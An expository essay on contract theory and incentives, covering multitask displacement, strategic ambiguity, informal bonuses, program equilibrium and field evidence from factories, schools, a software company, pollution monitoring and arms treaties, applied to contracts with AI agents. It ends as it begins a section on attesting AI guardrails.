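Suppose care is worth twice as much as work on the tests, so the value weights are (1, 2). If the requester could dictate the efforts, it would ask for 1 unit on the tests and 2 on care, and the surplus would be 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A measure that counts only the tests has weights (1, 0). The best α is then 1, and the provider puts 1 unit into the tests and none into care. The surplus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 20 per cent of the maximum. A measure that counts both tasks equally has weights (1, 1), and the best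 α is 1.5. The provider then puts 1.5 units into each task, which is too much for the tests and too little for care, but the surplus is 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, or 90 per cent of the maximum.

| Weights in the measure | cos θ | Share secured, exact check | Share secured, rσ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 20% | 10% |
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 90% | 60% |
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 100% | 83% |

A requester who can pay on only one measure can do much better with a rough measure of the whole job than with an exact measure of part of it. The measure with weights (1, 1) remains better than an exact check of the tests alone until rσ² exceeds 7.

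The provider does not shift effort away from care in any of these cases. With separable costs, a reward for work on the tests does not change the provider's cost of taking care. The provider takes no care whether the requester pays a flat fee or pays for the tests. The missing 80 per cent comes from paying on a measure that omits care, not from enforcing the tests strictly.

The angle also explains why a measure can be highly correlated with the requester's benefit and still be a poor basis for pay. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. Paying managers on earnings could still lead them to neglect long-term investment, which the share price reflects and current earnings do not. Test results could similarly mislead a requester. Tidy databases tend to pass more tests and migrate well whoever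 does the work, so pass rates and quality would be correlated across jobs even if paying for passes made no provider more careful. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same geometry to AI systems that learn from numerical rewards, considering the angle between a proxy reward and the true one.

### When the tasks also interact

Gibbons points out that the separable cost function excludes tasks that compete for the provider's attention. Budde removes this restriction and finds that the angle between the two sets of weights can be misleading. The relevant angle is the one between the efforts the provider chooses and the efforts that would be best, and it depends on how the tasks interact in the provider's cost function.

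In the worked example, the value weights are (1, 2) and an exact check covers only the tests. The provider does some work willingly, so Budde's measure is given here as a percentage of the possible gain over a flat fee. When γ is zero, paying on the check achieves 20 per cent of that gain, as before. When γ is 0.5, the best incentive is zero, so none of the gain is achieved. When γ is −0.5, work on the tests makes care easier, and the same check yields 57 per cent. Misdirection accounts for the 80 per cent lost at γ = 0, and displacement removes the remaining 20 per cent at γ = 0.5, where the tasks are substitutes.

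Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, but Budde gives a counterexample. A requester values only one of two complementary tasks and can pay on a measure of that task or on a measure that counts both equally. The second measure has twice the error variance, but the requester should still choose it if the provider is sufficiently risk-averse (r above 2). The provider responds to it so strongly that a weaker incentive suffices, which reduces the charge for risk. Once both measures are exact, this advantage disappears and the first, aligned measure is better.

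An exact measure can also unbalance a contract that rewards every task. With separable costs again, a separate measure for each task, the same value weights as before, and rσ² = 3 for both measures, the best incentives are 1/4 for the tests and 1/2 for care. The provider then puts twice as much effort into care as into the tests, which is the proportion the requester wants. If a proof makes the test measure exact, the best incentive for the tests rises to 1 while the one for care stays at 1/2. The surplus grows and care does not fall, but the provider now puts twice as much effort into the tests as into care.

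*Misaligned Agents* (2026) finds a similar bias when a manager with private information allocates a firm's resources. The best contract puts more weight on the well-measured dimension, and the manager allocates too many resources to it. Raising the reward on the poorly measured dimension does not correct this, because it encourages the manager to game that measure. The paper's main remedy is to be selective about which manager to appoint.

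## Why two parties may leave a checkable term out

In the models so far, only the provider makes choices after the parties sign, and the requester pays what the contract requires. In many agreements, though, both sides have work to do, and each can respond to the other's conduct. A requester that receives a badly converted database can refuse a follow-up project or stop answering the provider's questions. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that this freedom to respond can be worth more than an enforceable promise. If the enforcer cannot verify some part of the performance, they argued, it is often best to leave other, verifiable parts unspecified as well. They called this strategic ambiguity. Economists had usually explained gaps in contracts by the cost of writing clauses or by people's limited foresight.

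### A game in two stages

Suppose the hired agent first chooses the quality of the migration. High quality costs it 1 more than low quality and is worth 4 to the requester. The requester sees which it got, but the enforcer does not. Both sides then choose at the same time whether to cooperate on a reporting tool that uses the new database. They gain 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gains 0 and the other gains 2. The enforcer can check cooperation, so the parties could make it a binding term.

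| Contract | What both sides expect | Provider's payoff, high quality | Provider's payoff, low quality | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation fixed | Both always cooperate | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperation left open | Both cooperate only after high quality | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Cooperation left open | Neither ever cooperates | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the contract fixes cooperation, the provider saves 1 by choosing low quality and loses nothing. If the contract leaves cooperation open and both sides make it depend on quality, the provider loses 2 from the lost cooperation when it chooses low quality, so it chooses high. The threat to refuse cooperation after low quality is credible because a side that expects the other to refuse gets 1 by also refusing and 0 by cooperating alone.

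The open contract permits the best outcome but does not guarantee it, because the parties might instead end up in the third row of the table, where they never cooperate. If they assign probability q to the second row and 1 − q to the third, the open contract is better on average only when 9q + 2(1 − q) > 6, or q > 4/7. The provider gets 2 under the open contract and 3 under the fixed one, so the requester would have to pay it at least 1 at signing. The requester gets 7 instead of 3, so it could pay up to 4 without being worse off.

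The threat also depends on both sides choosing at the same time. If the requester could visibly cooperate first, the provider would follow, because it would then get 3 by cooperating and only 2 by staying out. The requester would cooperate first even after low quality, and a provider that expected this would choose low quality. An AI agent that can prove it has already committed its share of the work may therefore weaken its own threat.

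### When ambiguity helps

Sanga (2017), in a paper also called *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, restates Bernheim and Whinston's conditions. In their model, a court cannot tell some actions apart, so it can only hold each party to a group of actions that look alike. A contract is strategically ambiguous if it lets a party choose between groups when it could have restricted that party to one.

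Two parties gain nothing by leaving a checkable term out if they act at the same moment, never randomise, and can agree on which equilibrium to play. They could instead write a contract that requires the checkable actions they would have chosen without the term. Neither party wanted to deviate when it had more options, so neither will when it has fewer. This argument fails when one party acts first, because the new contract also rules out the response that deterred the first party from deviating.

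Bernheim and Whinston found that ambiguity can help when the parties move in sequence and their actions are strategic complements. This means that more of one party's action makes the other want to do more of its own, which is different from the complements in cost of the multitask model. Sanga gives an example with an employee who first decides whether to compete with the employer after leaving. No court will enforce a promise not to. The employer then decides what to pay. Each cell shows the employee's payoff and then the employer's:

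| | Wages and severance | Wages only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee does not compete | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Employee competes | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |

If the employee turns down the job, both get 0. Without a contract, the employer would pay nothing, so the employee turns down the job. A contract that fixes both wages and severance leads the employee to compete, and the employer loses 2. The contract that works guarantees wages but leaves severance to the employer's discretion. The employer then prefers to pay severance to an employee who has not competed (a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and to withhold it from one who has (−1 rather than −2). The employee therefore does not compete and gets 3, while the employer gets 2.

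The employer's response here is in its own interest regardless of what anyone expects. In the two-stage game, high quality does not make cooperation any more attractive, and the response depends entirely on what the two sides expect of each other.

Sanga also considers an employer that would rather not pay severance even to a loyal employee, with the payoffs of 2 and 1 in the top row reversed. It pays only if it cares enough about future recruits, who will refuse to work for it after a broken promise. Withholding severance gains it 1 now and loses it 1 in every later period, so it will pay severance if it values next period's income at more than half of today's. Without any contract it could also withhold wages, for a total gain of 2, so it would keep its promises only if it valued next period's income at more than two thirds of today's. Ambiguity is therefore useful when the employer's valuation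 is between one half and two thirds, because a more patient employer needs no contract and a less patient one would withhold severance anyway.

To test the theory, Sanga collected 422 employment contracts that large American technology companies had disclosed to regulators. California voids clauses that forbid former employees to compete, while most other states enforce reasonable ones. Of the contracts under California law, 26 per cent had such a clause, compared with 85 per cent of the others. Among contracts with the clause, 83 per cent of those in California paid severance in instalments for at least as long as the clause lasted, compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. Paying in instalments allowed the employer to stop paying an executive who joined a competitor.

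Sanga treats this as deliberate ambiguity, arguing that California courts would very probably refuse to enforce severance that depends on a void promise. But companies would have the same reason to pay in instalments if courts did enforce the severance, and the contracts would then provide for ordinary conditional payments, with no deliberate ambiguity. The evidence fits the theory, but how well it supports the theory depends heavily on Sanga's reading of the law.

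### Whether the threat survives renegotiation

If the provider chooses low quality in the two-stage game, each side gets 1, but each could get 3 if they signed a new contract that fixes cooperation. A provider that expects this new contract chooses low quality, so the open contract does no better than the fixed one.

How much renegotiation weakens the threat depends partly on its cost. If renegotiating costs each side k, the provider gets 3 − k after low quality, which is more than the 2 it gets for high quality only if k is below 1. If k is between 1 and 2, the parties would still renegotiate after low quality, but the provider would end up with less than 2, so it has no reason to deliver low quality.

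Bargaining power also matters because the requester may demand money to sign the new contract. That contract raises the joint payoff from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. If renegotiation is free and the provider keeps a share s of the gain, it gets 1 + 4s after low quality. The threat deters low quality only if s is below one quarter. An equal split gives the provider 3, which makes low quality worthwhile.

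AI agents can exchange offers quickly and at almost no cost, so k is close to zero for them. In this game, their threat is credible only if the requester takes more than three quarters of the gain or cannot agree to a new contract after low quality. A smart contract that nobody can amend does not prevent a new agreement, because the parties can sign a second contract alongside it. The requester's program would have to be unable to sign one, and the provider would have to know this. Even then, the requester's operator would be tempted to replace the program after receiving a low-quality database.

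Sanga's employment example holds up better when the parties can renegotiate. Once the employee has competed, adding severance would give the employee 2 and cost the employer 1, leaving a gain of 1 to share. Even an employee who captured all of that gain would end up with 3, no more than for not competing. *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail* (Watson, 2001) makes the general point that when parties can renegotiate, the timing and nature of their own actions affect what a contract can achieve.

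### Lost sanctions and diverted effort

Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, distinguishes leaving out a checkable term to keep a threat from leaving it out to avoid diverting effort, which was Holmström and Milgrom's reason. In the two-stage game, high quality lowers the provider's payoff by 1 whether or not the contract fixes cooperation, so quality and cooperation do not compete for effort. Enforcing cooperation only removes the penalty for low quality. The resulting fall in quality is still displacement, because enforcing a checked term causes it, but more computation would not prevent it. An experimenter could use this difference to tell the two mechanisms apart. If a larger computation budget restores care with rare records, the provider was probably short of effort. If care stays low until the requester can respond to it, the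 loss of the penalty is the more likely cause.

The obligations that matter can also belong to different parties. The home contractor shifts attention because the owner rewards one of the contractor's own tasks, whereas a sanction can disappear because the contract binds the requester. An escrow that pays automatically when the tests pass may have both effects, giving the provider a reason to concentrate on the tests and stopping the requester from withholding payment for garbled addresses.

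A requester can instead keep its discretion by writing a strict clause and not enforcing it. Iossa and Spagnolo's *Contracts as Threats* shows that a clause requiring a verifiable but costly and inefficient task can support good performance on a valuable task that no contract can cover. The requester ignores the clause as long as the provider does the valuable task well. A Brunel University paper on the same idea, *Contracts as threats*, notes as a casual observation that buyers in procurement seldom apply contractual penalties even when breaches are easy to verify. An escrow that applies every penalty automatically prevents this arrangement unless the acceptance rule lets the requester waive a breach.

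### Fixed prices

Fixing a price can also prevent the parties from adjusting it to quality. Suppose the requester renews a database hosting service each year, and high quality again costs the provider 1 and is worth 4 to the requester. If the parties leave the price open until the requester has seen the quality, the provider has a reason to supply high quality because it can charge up to 4 more for it. If they fix the price in advance, the provider saves 1 by cutting quality and loses no revenue. The parties then lose a joint gain of 3, so in this example the price clause is worse than no contract.

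Leaving the price open is also risky. Once the requester has connected its systems to the host, moving is expensive, so the provider can raise the price. A provider that does not know how expensive moving would be may charge too much and lose the customer, even though both would have gained from continuing at a lower price.

In *Optimal Contracts with Lock-In*, Farrell and Shapiro (1989) studied buyers who pay such set-up costs and sellers whose quality no third party can verify. If the set-up costs are observable, the parties can reach the best outcome even without a long-term contract. If the costs are not observable, a long-term contract on price can do strictly better than a series of short ones, even though it leaves quality out. The outcome may then be low quality with no switching, or efficient quality with some buyers switching when they should not. Whether to fix the price therefore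 depends on which loss is larger.

### Better measures and informal bonuses

In a one-off deal, the right to withhold the fee is a poor sanction, because the requester gains as much by keeping the fee after good work as after bad and so would keep it either way. But if the parties expect to deal again, the requester can promise a bonus for work it judges good and pay it to preserve the provider's trust.

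*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how Lincoln Electric, a welding-equipment maker famous for its piece rates, also paid bonuses based on managers' assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In a typical year, these bonuses made up half of a worker's pay. The paper's model combines an informal bonus of this kind, which no court enforces, with formal pay based on an imperfect measure.

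In the model, the provider's effort a is the probability that its work produces a valuable result. The probability of a good measured result is μa, where μ varies from job to job and averages 1. The provider knows μ before it starts, but the requester never observes it. When μ is high, the provider can score well without achieving much, and when μ is low, good work barely affects the score. The variance of μ, v, represents how distorted the measure is. With formal pay alone, the parties achieve 1/(1 + v) of the ideal surplus.

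The requester keeps its promise of a bonus b if

i × b ≤ V − V0,

where i is its interest rate per job, V is its profit per job with both kinds of pay, and V0 is its profit per job after it has broken the promise and lost the provider's trust. It would then use formal pay alone, or stop dealing and earn zero if formal pay alone would make a loss.

Suppose a valuable result is worth $800, effort costs the provider $1,600 × a², and i is 5 per cent. The ideal effort is then 1/4, and it yields a surplus of $100 per job. If the provider could earn $40 elsewhere, the best arrangements are as follows:

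| Distortion v | Surplus with formal pay alone | Best credible informal bonus | Surplus with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $800 | $100 |
| 0.4 | $71 | $480 | $95 |
| 0.25 | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| 0.1 | $91 | $0 | $91 |
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Reducing the distortion v from 1 to 0.25 lowers the surplus from $100 to $80. With less distortion, formal pay is a better fallback, so the requester has less to lose by breaking its promise, and the provider stops believing in the bonus. Any further reduction in v raises the surplus, but only a perfect measure brings it back to $100. Tests that track the value of the work more closely would reduce v, but a cryptographic proof of the measured result would not change it.

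A better measure can also make an informal bonus credible. Suppose the provider could earn $70 elsewhere. With v at 1, no combination of formal and informal pay is both credible and profitable. With v at 0.5, formal pay alone yields a surplus of $67, which is less than the provider's $70 alternative, and an informal bonus alone is still not credible. Combining the two, with a bonus of about $516, leaves the requester about $26 per job. The requester keeps its promise because breaking it would end a profitable relationship and leave the requester with nothing. The version published in 1994 stresses that good formal contracts can rule out informal ones that would have been ideal, and that in other cases neither kind is profitable without the other.

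Baker and colleagues also study a deliberately vague contract, in which the parties agree exactly how to measure performance but leave part of the reward to the requester's judgement. The requester can then correct for jobs on which a high score was easy to get. This again depends on trust, because the requester could claim that any high score was easy to get.

### Agents that read each other's code

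A requester would need less discretion later if it knew in advance exactly what the provider would do. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. His main example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player then gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so ordinary players who meet only once both defect.

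Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, that program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes in this way, provided each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile because one extra space in the text can end cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid this with programs that use mathematical proofs about each other, so two differently written programs can still cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead. His program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that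 response. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

In the two-stage game, the requester could submit a program that cooperates only if the provider's code will produce high quality. This would secure the joint payoff of 9 without anyone having to verify quality afterwards. The threat not to cooperate would survive renegotiation as long as nobody could replace the programs or make a new agreement outside them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at making such conditional commitments and at making their inner workings understandable to others.

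All of this assumes that the program each side reads is the one that runs, that the reader can work out what it will do, and that it controls everything that affects the other side's payoff. Even if the migration program in the database example contains no instruction to keep the data, its operator could still copy the disk. If the program sends difficult records to an AI model on another computer, its code does not determine how carefully that model will handle them.

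*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* argues that perfectly observable strategies are not a coherent assumption, because for any complete list of strategies someone could devise a new one that responds to those on the list. The paper instead lets players observe strategies only coarsely, which can still support cooperation. But if an agent can read only part of what governs the other's conduct, its program can respond only to that part, and conduct that depends on the rest is again an unverifiable term.

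## Evidence from workers, schools, regulated firms and treaties

Researchers measuring displacement in a real workplace have to observe the unchecked term without the workers knowing, because workers who expect someone to look at it may treat it as though it were checked. Many tests of the multitask model used records that the employer could also see, and *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports that their results were mixed and the effects small. In the paper's own experiment, inspectors secretly examined factory workers' output.

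### Factory workers and a bonus for quantity

The experiment took place between 2009 and 2012 in five firms in Fujian, China, that made clocks, alarms and satellite-navigation devices. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock mechanisms. Their employers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5 per cent of the products and kept no record of who had made each item, so workers could expect their care to go practically unobserved.

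After several hours of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit they produced above an hourly target. The target was about a quarter above average output, and in one session the bonus added roughly 40 per cent to the day's pay. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their "unceasing hard work". The groups then swapped, so the researchers could compare the same worker with and without the bonus. The thank-you letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent, so comparing the bonus with no letter at all would have overstated the bonus's effect.

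The inspectors counted defects as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made. Three of the firms paid by the hour and two paid by the piece, and the results differed sharply between them:

| Usual pay | Workers | Effect of bonus on output | Defect rate, letter only | Defect rate, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | 64 | +34% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | 62 | +4% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
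| All | 126 | +18% | 1.23% | 1.63% |

The output effects are regression estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages, and the defect rates are simple averages. As Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, the bonus led workers on hourly wages to produce a third more, and their defect rate also rose by a third.

The size of the loss in quality is uncertain. Across all workers, the difference in average defect rates between the bonus and the letter has a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual standard of significance. The effect is clearer and much larger in the paper's regression, where the bonus makes hourly workers' defect rate 2.6 times as high. But the regression uses the logarithm of the defect rate, which is undefined at zero. A quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, so the researchers added one ten-millionth to every rate. A rise from zero to 2 per cent then counts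 as a 200,000-fold increase, so a few more hours with at least one defect can have a large effect on the estimate. The researchers report that the conclusion is the same when they use the defect rate itself.

Despite the displacement, the bonus raised output net of defects, the paper's own measure of success, in every version of the analysis. The experiment did not examine profits, so it does not show whether the firms gained overall. That would depend on how much they paid in bonuses and how much a faulty clock cost them.

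The bonus did not affect quality where workers already earned a piece rate, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because those workers were already producing close to their limit. The bonus barely increased their output, so it diverted little effort from care. The researchers derive this prediction by assuming that the marginal cost of effort rises ever more steeply. In the worked example with quadratic costs, by contrast, each increase in α removes the same amount of care until none is left. The usual piece rate might also have reduced care before the experiment began, which a study of an additional bonus would miss.

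The difference may also have nothing to do with pay. The firms chose their own pay systems, and most hourly workers packed products, while piece-rate workers wedged clock parts or twisted metal threads. With the letter alone, the piece-rate workers' defect rate was about one twentieth of the hourly workers' rate, so their tasks may have offered fewer chances to be careless. The journal version of the study, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), likewise finds a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers with a flat base salary.

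### When someone might notice

Managers in the Chinese factories could see unusually little of the quality of the work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Tanjim Hossain and John List offered bonuses for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe. Hong and colleagues report that these workers did not sacrifice quality for quantity. No contract rewarded quality in either experiment, but careless workers in the earlier one risked displeasing their managers.

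An experiment with academic referees shows a similar contrast within a single job. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before a deadline, and they became much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change, but their reports to the papers' authors, to whom they were anonymous, became slightly shorter. The referees cut back only where their reputation was not at risk, though a shorter report is not necessarily a worse one.

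The car-glass company that Edward Lazear studied paid its installers a piece rate but made them replace any faulty windscreen at their own cost. Because this penalized poor quality, the case is a weaker test of displacement than it may seem, and it provides little evidence of how people treat a term that nobody checks.

Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, tried to explain why the evidence for the standard prediction was mixed. In their experiments, workers on piece rates produced higher-quality work than workers on a flat wage. They argue that workers do not know how well an employer can monitor them. An employer that could not monitor quality would be unwise to pay by the piece, so workers read the offer of a piece rate as a sign that their employer can, and they take more care in case their work is checked.

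A piece rate can send this signal only if workers are unsure how closely their employer monitors them. The workers in Fujian had little reason to be unsure, because they knew the factories' usual inspections and most had seen similar bonuses in busy seasons. Some of the other studies involved temporary workers, who would have known less about their employer. If this explanation is right, the improvement in quality should shrink as workers learn that nobody inspects their work.

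Workers may also take care because they feel well treated. Min-Taec Kim and Robert Slonim found that people who received a high flat wage for entering data made fewer errors but did not enter more data. Holmström and Milgrom assume this kind of willing effort in their model, and here it went into accuracy, which an employer would find harder to measure than quantity.

### Software developers with an output target

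In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it. The target did not cover how carefully they reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

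| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did more careful work in total, although these figures look like displacement. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so the number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds even though their share nearly halved. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Because the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, careful review could not keep up with the amount of new code.

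The available measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither measure captures undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain. The target also excluded the company's costs. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

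He and colleagues also checked whether developers had misdirected their effort to meet the target. A developer could meet it by splitting one change into several small ones, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in output. These checks make it unlikely that developers merely inflated the count, though they do not show how valuable the extra code was.

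The study cannot show whether the target caused the decline in the share of changes that people reviewed, because every developer faced the target from the same date and there is no comparison group. Output rose by only about 10 per cent around the announcement. It rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and continued to grow as the developer used it more. The researchers measured the effect of the tools, not the target, by comparing developers who had adopted AI with colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5 times.

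AI made code faster to write, but the number of reviewers did not grow at the same rate. A company with the same tools and no target might have had the same review backlog. The target may have added to the backlog by encouraging developers to adopt the tools, but estimating how much would require comparing the company with similar ones that set no target or a different one.

### Teachers and exam scores

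Schools provide some of the cleanest comparisons because researchers could randomly choose which ones received an incentive. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 50 of them, a Dutch charity offered teachers prizes for good or improved results on district exams in 1998 and 1999. The prizes were goods such as suits and tea sets, worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. They depended on the school's average result in grades 4 to 8, and 24 of the 50 schools won one.

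The charity tried to prevent schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exam by giving absent pupils a mark of 15 on each multiple-choice paper, when guessing would have earned about 25. It also counted every pupil enrolled at the start, to give schools a reason to stop pupils from dropping out.

Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two thirds of the increase came from more pupils sitting the exam. The dropout rate did not change. Pupils who took the district exams also scored higher, especially on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they had learned techniques for answering them. The charity also gave pupils separate exams that did not affect the prizes, and the improvement on these was small and not statistically significant. The gains on the prize formula did not last after the programme ended.

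Teachers held more test-preparation sessions but did not come to school more often or set more homework. In interviews, 75 per cent of them claimed to have increased homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference between the two groups of schools, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports about terms that nobody checks.

The results are strong evidence of misdirection. The teachers found ways to raise the formula's score that added little to pupils' broader knowledge. However, there is no sign of displacement, because teacher attendance, homework and results on the unrewarded exams were no worse than in the comparison schools. Teachers there were absent about 20 per cent of the time, so poor attendance in the prize schools was residual defection that the incentive neither caused nor fixed.

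Test preparation did not displace ordinary teaching, probably in part because Kenyan teachers usually held these sessions in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. The extra work might still have left them more tired in class.

In Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman's experiment in rural India, teachers' bonuses depended on results in maths and language, but pupils also improved in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. Hong and colleagues say that both the Kenyan and Indian experiments raised rewarded results without harming unrewarded ones.

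The Indian results suggest that the rewarded and unrewarded tasks are complements, though not necessarily because doing one makes the other easier for teachers. Pupils who read better can learn more from a science textbook even if the science teacher works no harder, so rewarded work on reading can itself improve unrewarded results in science. Multiple-choice technique does not help pupils in the same way on a different kind of exam, which may partly explain why the Kenyan gains were narrower.

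Averages can also hide displacement among particular people. Roland Fryer and Richard Holden ran an experiment that paid pupils, rather than teachers, for academic work, and found harmful effects on other work among low-achieving pupils but not among high-achieving ones. An average across both groups could show little or no harm even though the pupils most in need of help were harmed.

### Health care and air pollution

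Public ratings can act as incentives because customers may choose a provider with better scores. Feng Lu studied American nursing homes after the government began to publish some measures of their quality but not others. The homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Hong and colleagues list the study among those that give some support to the multitask model. Because Lu used observational data, other changes in nursing homes are harder to rule out as causes than in a randomised experiment.

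Kathleen Mullen, Richard Frank and Meredith Rosenthal studied performance pay for American medical groups and found no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded care. This is weak evidence against displacement, though it is sometimes cited as such, because if the payments did not persuade doctors to put more effort into the rewarded care, there was no reason for the other care to suffer. American hospitals may also have to publish quality measures that carry no payment. Julia James suggested that this public reporting might explain why performance pay had no significant effect in some hospitals.

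Monitoring can also be limited to certain days. In the United States, some air-pollution monitors take a sample only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou used satellite measurements and found that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off.

This shows that polluters or local governments respond to the schedule, but it does not by itself establish displacement. Suppose a town would emit 100 units of pollution a day without monitoring, and emits 94 on the one day in six that is monitored. If it emits 100 on each of the other five days, monitoring has reduced total pollution, and what remains on those days is residual defection. If factories instead postpone dirty work until the monitor is off, the town might emit 101.2 units on each of those five days. The total is then the same as without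 monitoring, and the extra 1.2 units a day are displacement. Satellite data would show that unmonitored days are dirtier in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how dirty those days would have been without monitoring.

### Missile launchers and warheads

In an arms treaty, each side is both requester and provider. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, which came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It barred both sides for five years from starting to build additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and it limited launchers on submarines. Each side used its own satellites and other surveillance to check the other.

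Each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile. The agreement set no limit on warheads per missile, and during the 1970s both countries fitted many of their missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The number of warheads therefore grew even though the agreement restricted launchers.

The limit on launchers may have encouraged the growth in warheads, because a country that wants more warheads and cannot add launchers has a stronger reason to put several on each missile. But the United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement, and the Soviet Union might have followed anyway. The growth could therefore have been mostly residual defection.

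Other developments make the effect harder to isolate. American planners wanted multiple warheads partly to overwhelm missile defences, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two countries signed on the same day, weakened that reason by restricting those defences. Technology was also making warheads smaller and more accurate. The case illustrates how an agreement can omit what surveillance cannot easily count, but nobody can measure the effect of that omission, because there is only one pair of rivals and no way to observe how many warheads they would have built without the limit on launchers.

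### Why the results differ

Many of the differences depend on whether the incentive changed the checked outcome at all. The bonus hardly affected output in the piece-rate factories, and performance pay hardly affected the rewarded medical care, so neither result provides much evidence about how a larger response would have affected the unchecked work. The hourly workers in Fujian responded strongly, and the quality of their work fell.

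Whether other work suffers also depends on where the extra effort comes from. A worker who packs 34 per cent more clocks in an hour has 25 per cent less time to take care over each one, which is close to the substitutes condition in Holmström and Milgrom's model. The Kenyan teachers could hold additional sessions outside school hours, and the software developers had tools that let them write more code in the same time. A provider with spare capacity, or with technology that makes the checked task easier, can do more of that task without putting less effort into something else. But as the software company found, the same amount of attention may not be enough when there is much more work to review.

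Time pressure may not be the whole explanation, even in the factories. The thank-you letter alone raised the output of hourly workers by about 22 per cent, and the regression shows no increase in their defect rate. The simple averages show more defects than in the initial period, but they weight sessions of different lengths differently. If the regression is right, the workers could speed up considerably without making more mistakes, and only the bonus gave them a reason to take less care.

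The explanation based on whether people expect to be noticed has the most direct support. Bonuses for quantity reduced quality when managers could not trace defects to a worker, but not in the earlier experiment at one of the same factories, where managers could see the quality. Similarly, the referees were doing a single job for a single journal, and they wrote less only in the part that did not carry their name. Complements are a plausible explanation for why subjects without a bonus improved in the Indian schools, but it is unclear from the results whether teachers also put more effort into those subjects. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by giving some workers more time per unit and telling others that inspectors can trace their mistakes.

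## What attestation, proofs and escrow establish about an AI agent

Managers, examiners and satellites in these studies observed only part of the work. Machine checks have more exact limits, because each one establishes a precise statement about a program, a computation or a payment and gives no information about terms outside it. If strict enforcement shifts where an AI agent defects, the shift will be toward terms these statements don't cover.

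### Attestation

A developer that offers an AI agent as an online service may claim to run a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's actions and answers and blocks unsafe ones. Users cannot see whether the guardrail runs, and developers rarely want to publish the rest of the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses remote attestation to let a developer prove the claim while keeping the agent private.

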